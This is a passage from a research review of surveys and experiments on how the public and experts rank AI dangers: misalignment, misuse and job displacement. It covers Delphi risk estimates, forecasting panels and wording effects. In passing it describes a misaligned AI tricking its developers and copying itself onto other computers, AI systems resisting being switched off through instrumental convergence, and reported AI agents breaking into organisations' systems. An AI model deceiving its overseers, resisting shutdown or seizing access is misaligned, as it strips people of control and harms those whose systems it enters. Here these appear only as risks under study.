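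### Results that survive a change of wording

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 that asked about AI in different ways. All five used random samples. He left out polls of online volunteers, which can be badly inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in a Pew survey that used a random sample.

All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI, but the margin varied a lot. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. It offered no middle answer, and 55% said harm while 34% said good. If Pew's respondents had split in the same proportions, about 28 of the 37 points in the middle would have gone to the positive side and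 9 to the negative. This is a rough calculation because the questions differ, but it suggests that more of the people who choose a middle answer lean positive than negative.

Roser's comparison covers overall opinion of AI, not the order of its dangers, but part of that order also holds up, with privacy ranking above jobs in three differently worded surveys. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online, 58% on jobs and 51% on the accuracy of news. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll from April in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation. Pew's 2024 survey also found more concern about personal data than about jobs.

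Misuse also ranked above misalignment in Quinnipiac's forced choice and in the German ratings, as the psychometric studies would predict. It is less certain whether the public ranks misalignment above or below displacement. The Annenberg surveys did not include loss of control among their 13 areas, and the two dangers were about level in the AP-NORC poll. When asked about likelihood, people put displacement well ahead. About seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 27% of voters in Jain's poll thought extinction likely.

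### Before and after the summer of 2026

The break-ins by AI agents and the public warnings from AI company employees gave misalignment a lot of publicity in the summer of 2026. If vivid examples change how people rank dangers, people should have answered the same question differently before and after that publicity.

Like the Quinnipiac and Annenberg surveys, those by the Pew Research Center (2026) and Gallup (2026) include repeated questions, as does Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). Quinnipiac's figures on jobs come from a trend table that the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) published in March.

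| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative (Annenberg) | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19%, late 2024 | 30%, August 2026 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs (Pew) | 64%, August 2024 | 71%, June 2026 |
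| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs (Gallup) | 73%, 2025 | 79%, 2026 |

Quinnipiac's question about daily life is the best test of whether pessimism rose overall, because it was asked once before the summer and again after most of it. The polls show no increase, although a poll of this size (1,397 people in March) could easily miss a change of two or three points. The question also covers only daily life, where few people expect to encounter a rogue AI agent. In the Rutgers surveys, anger about AI rose by 11 points over nearly two years, but much of that rise may have come before the summer.

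Annenberg's second survey ended on 19 July, too early to capture most of the summer's effect, but it does show that surveys can detect changes in opinion. Among the 1,241 respondents who had also taken the first survey, the share who opposed new data centres in their area rose by about 12 points in four months, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country hardly changed.

Expectations of job losses had already risen before the summer, by 14 points in Quinnipiac's polls and 7 in Pew's. While Pew's figure rose, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI went from 51% to 52%. People apparently began to see job losses as more likely without feeling much worse about AI as a whole. This is some evidence against the idea that one general feeling drives every judgment about AI.

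None of these trends shows whether the order of the dangers changed. Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier figure for either the survival question or the choice between humans and agents, so we can't tell whether the share who chose agents, now 33%, has risen or fallen since the spring. We know only that misuse still came first after months of news about AI agents. In January 2025, Dreksler, Law and colleagues had already complained in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that the field lacked good tracking studies. They drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions about AI, so the problem seems to be that pollsters seldom repeat their questions.

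Even a clear change would not show that the incidents caused it. An election campaign and a fight over data centres took place in the same months, and polls cannot separate their effects from those of the incidents. To find causes, researchers have to randomly assign people to see different information.

### Headlines about extinction

Critics of existential-risk warnings often say that such warnings distract people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

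In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, "or be capable of causing", various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix likelihood with severity. In the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, and in the third they used all three measures.

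Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points.

The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the result just missed significance (*p* = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction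 and not significant. Unlike the second, that experiment had no British participants, and everyone rated all the statements instead of one from each category. A small distracting effect in Britain therefore remains possible.

Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. A caption in the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, says that we fear for our jobs more than for our survival. That goes beyond the main results, because none of the three measures was about fear. Ruth, the bookkeeper, also thinks misalignment is the least likely of the three dangers, but she wants action on it first.

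Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is odd if they took the existential risks literally. The German public similarly gave criminal misuse a worse score than the destruction of humanity. The scale may also not go high enough to show how much worse a catastrophe would be.

Separate ratings are also a weak test of distraction, because a person can raise both scores at once. Attention and money are limited, so the critics are worried about something closer to a forced choice, such as which dangers a minister addresses in a single AI bill. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in the earlier experiments, but their main conclusion rests on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, accepts their result as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals,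 but points out that warnings could still affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Vivid stories, human-like language and arguments

Critics also suspect that people fear AI partly because journalists write about it as if it were a person that thinks and decides. Such language could make misalignment especially vivid, since a system that "wants" something is easier to picture as an enemy. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of such language between January and May 2026. They gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles that either described AI in human terms or presented the same content in plainer language. For example, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

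The language made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the articles about chatbots with those about recommendation systems, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including loss of control, and were inconclusive on the other. Reading such language every day for years could have a larger effect.

Another 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about AI replacing human workers did not change, and the data favoured "no change" by about seven to one. So a frightening text can worsen someone's general view of AI without changing every belief about it, much as the existential headlines did not consistently change ratings of immediate harms. But the questions about work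 were mostly about whether AI would match doctors and teachers, not about unemployment. The result was inconclusive for loss of control, which the articles should have affected most. Participants answered different questions about this before and after reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

A live argument can have a large effect, at least on people who choose to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if nobody impeded its development rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered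 their estimate and nobody raised it, perhaps because they had heard the arguments before.

The event had no control group, and the audience was already far more worried than the public. Attendees answered about only one danger, right after the discussion. The result shows that newcomers' estimates are easy to change, but not how long the change lasts or whether misalignment came to worry them more than other dangers.

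It is also unclear which part of a warning has the effect. The existential headlines and the Harvard talk could have made catastrophe seem more vivid, more likely and harder to control all at once. Li and colleagues came closer to isolating vividness in their study of AI failures. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios, either with or without a description of what went wrong. Only about 20 people read each version. Only those who read about the failure estimated how likely it was, so the study cannot show whether the description made failure seem more probable. A researcher could test controllability in the same way by giving two groups the same story about a rogue AI agent and telling only one of them that engineers can switch it off.

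## What experts rank highest when they must estimate likelihood and severity

Most polls let respondents decide what makes a danger serious. Since the autumn of 2025, several research groups have instead asked experts how likely AI is to cause harm of a certain size by a certain date. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It is one of the few studies to measure misalignment, misuse and displacement on the same scale.

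### Three rounds of estimates

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and read one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. The anonymity prevents experts from giving a famous professor's opinion extra weight. The experts gave their first answers in September 2025. In October and November they saw charts of everyone's ratings, the comments, and summaries of the comments, and could change their answers. The questionnaire came with each person's earlier answers already filled in, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

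To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers emailed people from a database they had compiled, asked participants to suggest colleagues, used their professional networks and let experts nominate themselves through a public form. They could track replies only for the first two methods, which yielded 163 completed surveys from 826 invitations. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics, policymakers and bank staff who manage AI risk. Only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company. Most of the panel were specialists in AI's risks, not ordinary AI researchers, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey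 may be unusually worried.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is harder to measure, such as a global collapse of democracy.

Each expert estimated likelihood and severity under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers deliberately kept the second description vague, so one expert may have pictured strict testing laws and another a voluntary code.

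Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, which left 125 potential raters for misalignment, 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, 66 for inequality and unemployment, and 34 for environmental harm.

### A near-tie at the top

The first five rows of the table are the study's top five by average severity.

| | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
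|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Outside the top five | Over 10% | 11% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" means AI concentrates wealth and power in a few hands. "False information" means misleading content that AI systems spread inadvertently.

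The order within the top five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The probabilities are also imprecise. Even the 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and false information (8.9% to 18.1%) overlap.

The experts ranked misuse, in the form of weapons and cyberattacks, at or near the top in every column. Misalignment missed the top five for severity, although the experts thought it was more likely to be catastrophic than false information, which made the top five.

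The formula for average severity helps to explain this. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic:

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

The step from severe to catastrophic counts for no more than the step from negligible to minor.

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Average severity |
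|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 40% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 2.65 |
| Lost jobs | 5% | 15% | 40% | 35% | 5% | 3.20 |

Lost jobs rank higher on average severity, even though rogue AI is four times as likely to be catastrophic. If each severity level were ten times as bad as the one below (1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000), rogue AI would score about 2,166 and lost jobs about 892. That scale would be closer to the study's definitions, in which substantial harm means 1 to 99 deaths and catastrophic harm means more than a million.

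The categories also overlap. An expert who expects a misaligned system to trick its developers and copy itself onto other computers could count that under misalignment or under dangerous capabilities. Some of the experts' fear of misalignment was therefore probably counted under dangerous capabilities, the category at the top of the table.

Competitive dynamics overlaps with almost every other risk, because a race does harm only through the unsafe systems it produces. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in his interview with Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Adding up the 24 probabilities would be a mistake, since the same disaster could appear in several of them.

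### Dangers that remain after reasonable efforts

With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment. The estimate for misalignment fell to 9%, compared with 11% for inequality and unemployment. With so few raters, that two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

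Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why some risks fell further than others. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, they may think that work has already begun, or the risks may have started higher and had more room to fall. The third reason cannot fully explain the differences. Power centralisation, misalignment and environmental harm all started at about 17% or 18%, if the figure for environmental harm in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026) is right, but they fell by about seven, eight and five percentage points respectively.

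In their comments, panellists described inequality and concentrated power as self-reinforcing problems. AI's owners collect the gains from automation, and the companies best placed to spread power more widely benefit from holding it. Engineers can test a model for misalignment before releasing it, but not for the unemployment it will cause.

### Greatest concerns and highest ratings

All 272 experts also chose up to three risks that most concerned them over the next five years. This time they chose from the whole list, including risks outside their expertise. The most common choices were:

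- weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%)
- power centralisation (23.5%)
- disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%)
- loss of consensus reality, meaning that people no longer agree on basic facts (21.6%)
- dangerous capabilities (21.6%)

If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, 12.5% of people would have picked each one, so even the top risk was picked only about twice as often as it would have been by chance. Inequality and unemployment again missed the top five, as did misalignment. PPC Land reports misalignment's share as 18%, but its article mislabels two of the five leading concerns, so that figure may belong to another risk.

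Competitive dynamics and false information ranked in the top five for severity but not for concern. Overreliance (trusting or depending on AI too much) had a much larger change in rank, from 8th for concern to 20th for severity.

Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. Risks outside a person's field may be more salient, or the severity scale may miss things that experts care about. The second seems especially plausible for overreliance. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, and damage to privacy and democracy, but not loneliness, emotional dependence or the loss of skills, so it would barely capture the harm to a teenager who gives up friends for a chatbot.

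The first explanation should be testable, because the data are publicly available. If salience is the reason, the 111 experts who said they knew about overreliance should have chosen it less often than the other 161.

The severity ranking also differs in that it compares the judgments of different people. Suppose ten specialists in algorithmic bias and ten in misalignment each give their own subject a 15% chance of catastrophe and the other subject 5%. If everyone rates both risks, each averages 10%. If people rate only their own subject, both average 15%, and misalignment would rank higher if its specialists were simply more pessimistic in general. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may be especially worried about their own areas.

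The list of concerns avoids this problem because everyone chose from the same 24 risks. But "concern" is vaguer than "severity", so neither ranking is simply the correct one.

### Forecasts of major harm from AI

The Delphi panellists did not need a record of accurate predictions. Another group of experts makes repeated forecasts for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the project as a three-year survey of top AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, so its experts are not a random sample of people who work on AI.

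The survey for Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked for the probability that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median answers were:

| Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public thought a major AI disaster was much less likely than the experts did, although polls show that the public is more concerned about AI. In the German rating study, too, the public gave lower likelihood scores than the experts but higher risk scores. Fifty deaths is also a low threshold for major harm, roughly the toll of one bad train crash, and some members of the public may have imagined something much bigger.

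Superforecasters gave such an event a slightly higher probability than the AI experts did. Both groups gave a 50% chance that, if it happens at all, it will happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of roughly 31% by 2035 for the experts (0.62 × 0.5) and 35% for the superforecasters.

Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation of AI. The top of the list therefore includes both misuse and malfunctions. Job displacement had no real chance of appearing because it happens over years, not in a single event.

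Experts in the survey also estimated the probability of a global catastrophe related to AI, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They did so for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

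| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The pace of AI progress therefore changes the experts' estimate for 2050 or 2100 by a factor of five. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow one. Two experts who agree on how dangerous a given AI system would be may still rank misalignment very differently if only one of them expects such systems by 2030.

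Medians also hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the project's first report, found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The Delphi panel was considerably more alarmed than the forecasting panel, which gave at most a one-in-four chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2031. The Delphi panel gave nearly the same chance, 21.5%, to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, even though its threshold for deaths was 1 million. This is partly because the Delphi study also counted harm to rights and institutions, and losses that build up over several years.

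The estimates also differ because the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues reports means, while the forecasting institute reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 1% but the mean is 5.9%. A few very worried panellists could therefore help explain why the Delphi study found at least a 5% chance of catastrophe for all 24 risks, including AI that works less well for some groups of people than for others. The answer format may also have contributed, because people who must divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in each.

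### Deaths, dollars and democracy on one scale

To compare a bioweapon with mass unemployment, researchers have to decide how much money is as bad as a death. The two studies used the same sum, $100 billion, but set it against very different numbers of deaths:

Delphi study: $100 billion ÷ 1,000,000 deaths = $100,000 per death

forecasting panel: $100 billion ÷ 50 deaths = $2 billion per death

These ratios affect which dangers rank highest, though neither team was trying to put a price on life. The Delphi study equates each death with a fairly small sum of money, so economic harms reach its top level easily. If two million workers each lost a year's pay of $50,000, the $100 billion total would count as catastrophic, just as a million deaths would. The forecasting panel's definition gives deaths much more weight relative to money. An AI error that caused a fatal plane crash would probably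 qualify, while one that cost $90 billion and killed nobody would not.

The Delphi scale doesn't equate deaths with money at a consistent rate. One death corresponds to $1 million at the bottom of the "substantial" level, but to $100,000 at the bottom of the "catastrophic" level.

Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after testing the survey on six people, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. But they left the upper limit for "severe" losses at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls between the two levels. Under the original threshold, fraud and unemployment would have counted as catastrophic at a tenth of the financial damage, and experts would presumably have given them higher probabilities of catastrophe.

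Even $100 billion may be quite low for harms that accumulate. The median expert on the forecasting panel predicted that, if AI progress is slow, the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would rise from $25 billion in 2026 to $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. If they rise steadily between those years, the total for 2026 to 2030 would be about $170 billion in the United States alone. Criminals would have stolen much of that without AI. A Delphi panellist who counts every fraud in which AI plays a part will therefore give a much higher probability than one who counts only the losses AI adds.

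Some panellists noticed this ambiguity. One asked whether the study meant total harm or the difference from a world without AI. A commenter on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post about the study, similarly suggested that because people now use AI for almost everything, experts might associate it with risks it has not increased.

The low monetary value assigned to a death did not put displacement at the top of the Delphi list, so the threshold cannot have outweighed everything else. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts can picture a security disaster crossing a threshold more easily than a gradual social change, which may have counteracted the effect of the low value. They also say that "authoritarian lock-in", an example of catastrophic harm to democracy, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, power centralisation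 ranked fourth despite having to meet a higher threshold than the other risks.

Misalignment has the opposite problem, because its worst outcome is far above the threshold for the top level of the scale. That level includes everything from a million deaths to human extinction, so an expert who expects extinction and one who expects a million deaths give the same answer. Ruth, the bookkeeper, had the same difficulty with a severity scale that stopped at 100.

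These problems also affect the study's policy argument. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk management frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That is hard to dispute for a million deaths but less obvious for a $100 billion loss spread over the world economy, and the experts' answers do not show which kind of catastrophe they had in mind.

### AI safety leaders and security professionals

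In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, answered a survey about their field. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers in the published results, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not just AI, was 25%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

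When the organisers asked this group which risks should get more or fewer resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more for preventing AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), human takeover averaged +0.78 and takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, although one might expect the group to put misalignment first given their work.

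The experts were asked where additional effort would do the most good, and their field already devotes a lot of effort to misalignment, so their answers do not mean that they think misalignment is less dangerous. Those who expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of today's jobs by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misalignment, and the others leaned towards fewer.

One critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people with broadly similar views, and that widely read memos for the meeting had argued for more work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. Either way, the survey covers one influential circle, not AI safety specialists in general.

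The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports on a survey of 111 national security professionals, conducted from 30 April to 15 July 2026. The institute sought people with significant experience in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence, military planning and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents included current and former officials, military officers and academics, and 47% had worked for the US Department of Defense. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, partnered with the institute on the project and supported it.

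These professionals ranked misuse by adversaries as the greatest AI threat to US national security, and 72% put it in their top three. Automated disinformation came second. The high ranking of hostile misuse doesn't fit Sjöberg's rule that experts play down the risks they manage, since countering it is their job. But self-selection may outweigh that effect, and they do not control adversaries the way an engineer controls a reactor.

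The experts' ranking changed when the questions became more specific. On the use of AI in nuclear command systems, they most feared a mistake, such as a false warning or an officer who trusts the computer too much under time pressure, rather than a deliberate attack. For warfare as a whole, they worried most that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can follow. People would then lose control even if the software did exactly what its makers intended, so this is not misalignment in the usual sense.

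Thirty-three percent of the security professionals expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050 that killed at least 10 million people. By comparison, the lowest probability that any of the 59 AI safety leaders gave for extinction or disempowerment was 5%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the safety leaders' question covered all causes and a period 50 years longer. Disempowerment also doesn't have to kill anyone. One safety leader put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Still, panels drawn from the two groups would lead to very different headlines about what "experts" believe.

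Neither survey is much use for ranking displacement, because the safety leaders were comparing risks to humanity's long-term future and the security professionals were comparing threats to national security. The Delphi study covered all three dangers, but its experts answered in 2025, before AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computer systems. The other three surveys also closed by mid-July 2026, so their answers predate most of the reaction to those incidents.

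Both the safety leaders and the security professionals gave high priority to people who deliberately use AI to do harm. The security professionals were thinking of hostile states, hackers and terrorists, while many of the safety leaders feared a takeover by a government or a small group that controlled powerful AI. One safety leader thought that national security agencies would probably deal with AI-assisted bioterrorism, but that the risk of an authoritarian state was more likely to come from those agencies.

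## Whether experts avoid the biases found in the public

The wording of a question, a general liking for a technology and easily remembered examples all influence how the public judges risk. Experts know more about AI, but that knowledge may not protect them from the same influences. They may also have biases of their own, since many of their jobs depend on AI's success or its dangers.

### One outcome, several wordings

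In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). AI has advanced so much since then that the forecasts are mostly of historical interest. But the survey is still a good test of how wording affects answers, because participants saw randomly assigned versions of some questions.

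Some participants estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together, and Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the 69-year gap. Participants who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs, which may have reminded them how much those jobs involve. They may also have imagined employers replacing everyone, although the question was only about whether machines could do the work.

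A headline about displacement could have used either date. The first would suggest that researchers expected machines to be able to replace all human labour within about 24 years, and the second that they expected this to take more than 90 years.

The answer format mattered too. Participants who named the year in which the chance for tasks would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Analysts also have to use judgement to turn such answers into a single date, because they must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

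For extinction, nearly every participant answered one of the first three questions in this table, as well as the fourth.

| Probability that… | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
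| the long-run outcome is extremely bad (such as extinction), supposing machines can do every task better than people | 5% | 9.0% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second question should have had a lower mean answer than the first, but it had a higher one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 100 surveys, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern (15.7% and 20.5%). Lay people make a similar mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, when they judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer statement that includes it. No researcher gave inconsistent answers, because none saw both questions. Some may also have taken the second question to be about what would happen if humans did lose control.

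The fourth question has the lowest mean estimate, even though its premise, that very capable machines exist, should raise the estimate. Participants had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the points they gave to good outcomes left fewer for catastrophe.

Still, all four medians are 5% or 10%, so wording changed the typical answer by at most a factor of two. Lay people's answers can change far more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower if they had first seen the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. A drop of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. The AI researchers saw no such examples, so nobody knows how far their estimates would have fallen.

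### The dispute over asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the London survey, object to asking researchers for such probabilities. They say the question treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, reveals little about how uncertain or divided they are, and leaves no room for those who think about risk in other terms. They also point out that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey that asked for these probabilities, focuses on existential risk.

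Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defended them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough and inconsistent. But governments rely on guesses about AI whenever they decide whether to regulate it or speed up its development, and Grace argues that guesses from thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. The survey answers also disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk.

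The complaint that the survey hides disagreement is only partly fair. On the first extinction question, the median answer was 5%, but the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. One participant in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. It was mainly journalists who left out this disagreement. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines all gave some version of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That claim also goes further than the median answer, because the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability was for literal extinction, and that some participants wrote about other outcomes.

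When participants in the same survey rated concern instead of probability, their answers resembled those from London. The spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86% of them. The figure was 79% for manipulation of public opinion and 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. The two teams' respondents seem to have had similar worries, so the teams disagree mainly about whether to ask about concern or probability.

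AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon", and the 2023 figures appear to be the latest published.

### Feelings and wishes

Many experts who expect good outcomes from AI also see danger in it, which would be unlikely if they judged it by one overall good or bad feeling. The link between perceived risk and benefit was weaker among the German study's experts than among the public. In the 2023 survey, 48% of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. The five-box format probably encouraged such answers, as it may have in the Delphi study.

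Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found more reason to suspect bias among 111 AI experts, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Experts who wanted AGI soon agreed more that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" than those who never wanted it, averaging 3.4 versus 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. This could be wishful thinking, since wanting AGI doesn't make an off switch work. But someone with good reasons to trust the off switch also has less reason to delay AGI.

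The experts' beliefs about AI tended to come in two sets. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and thought that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others expected AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought that researchers should be concerned. Careful reasoning can produce a consistent set of beliefs as easily as a gut feeling can, so the correlations between these beliefs don't show which one produced them.

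### Experts who don't know the safety literature

Field also asked the experts how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from the literature on AI safety. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. A system that fills warehouse orders and one that proves theorems would both fail at their work if somebody turned them off, so both have a reason to prevent it.

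This is a central argument for thinking that misalignment could be dangerous, but only 21% of the experts knew the term fairly well or well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Only 2% were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" the term, which understates what the experts knew.)

Experts who knew less of the safety literature tended to be less concerned, but the relationship is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people knew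 the term well, so the 15% is about four people.

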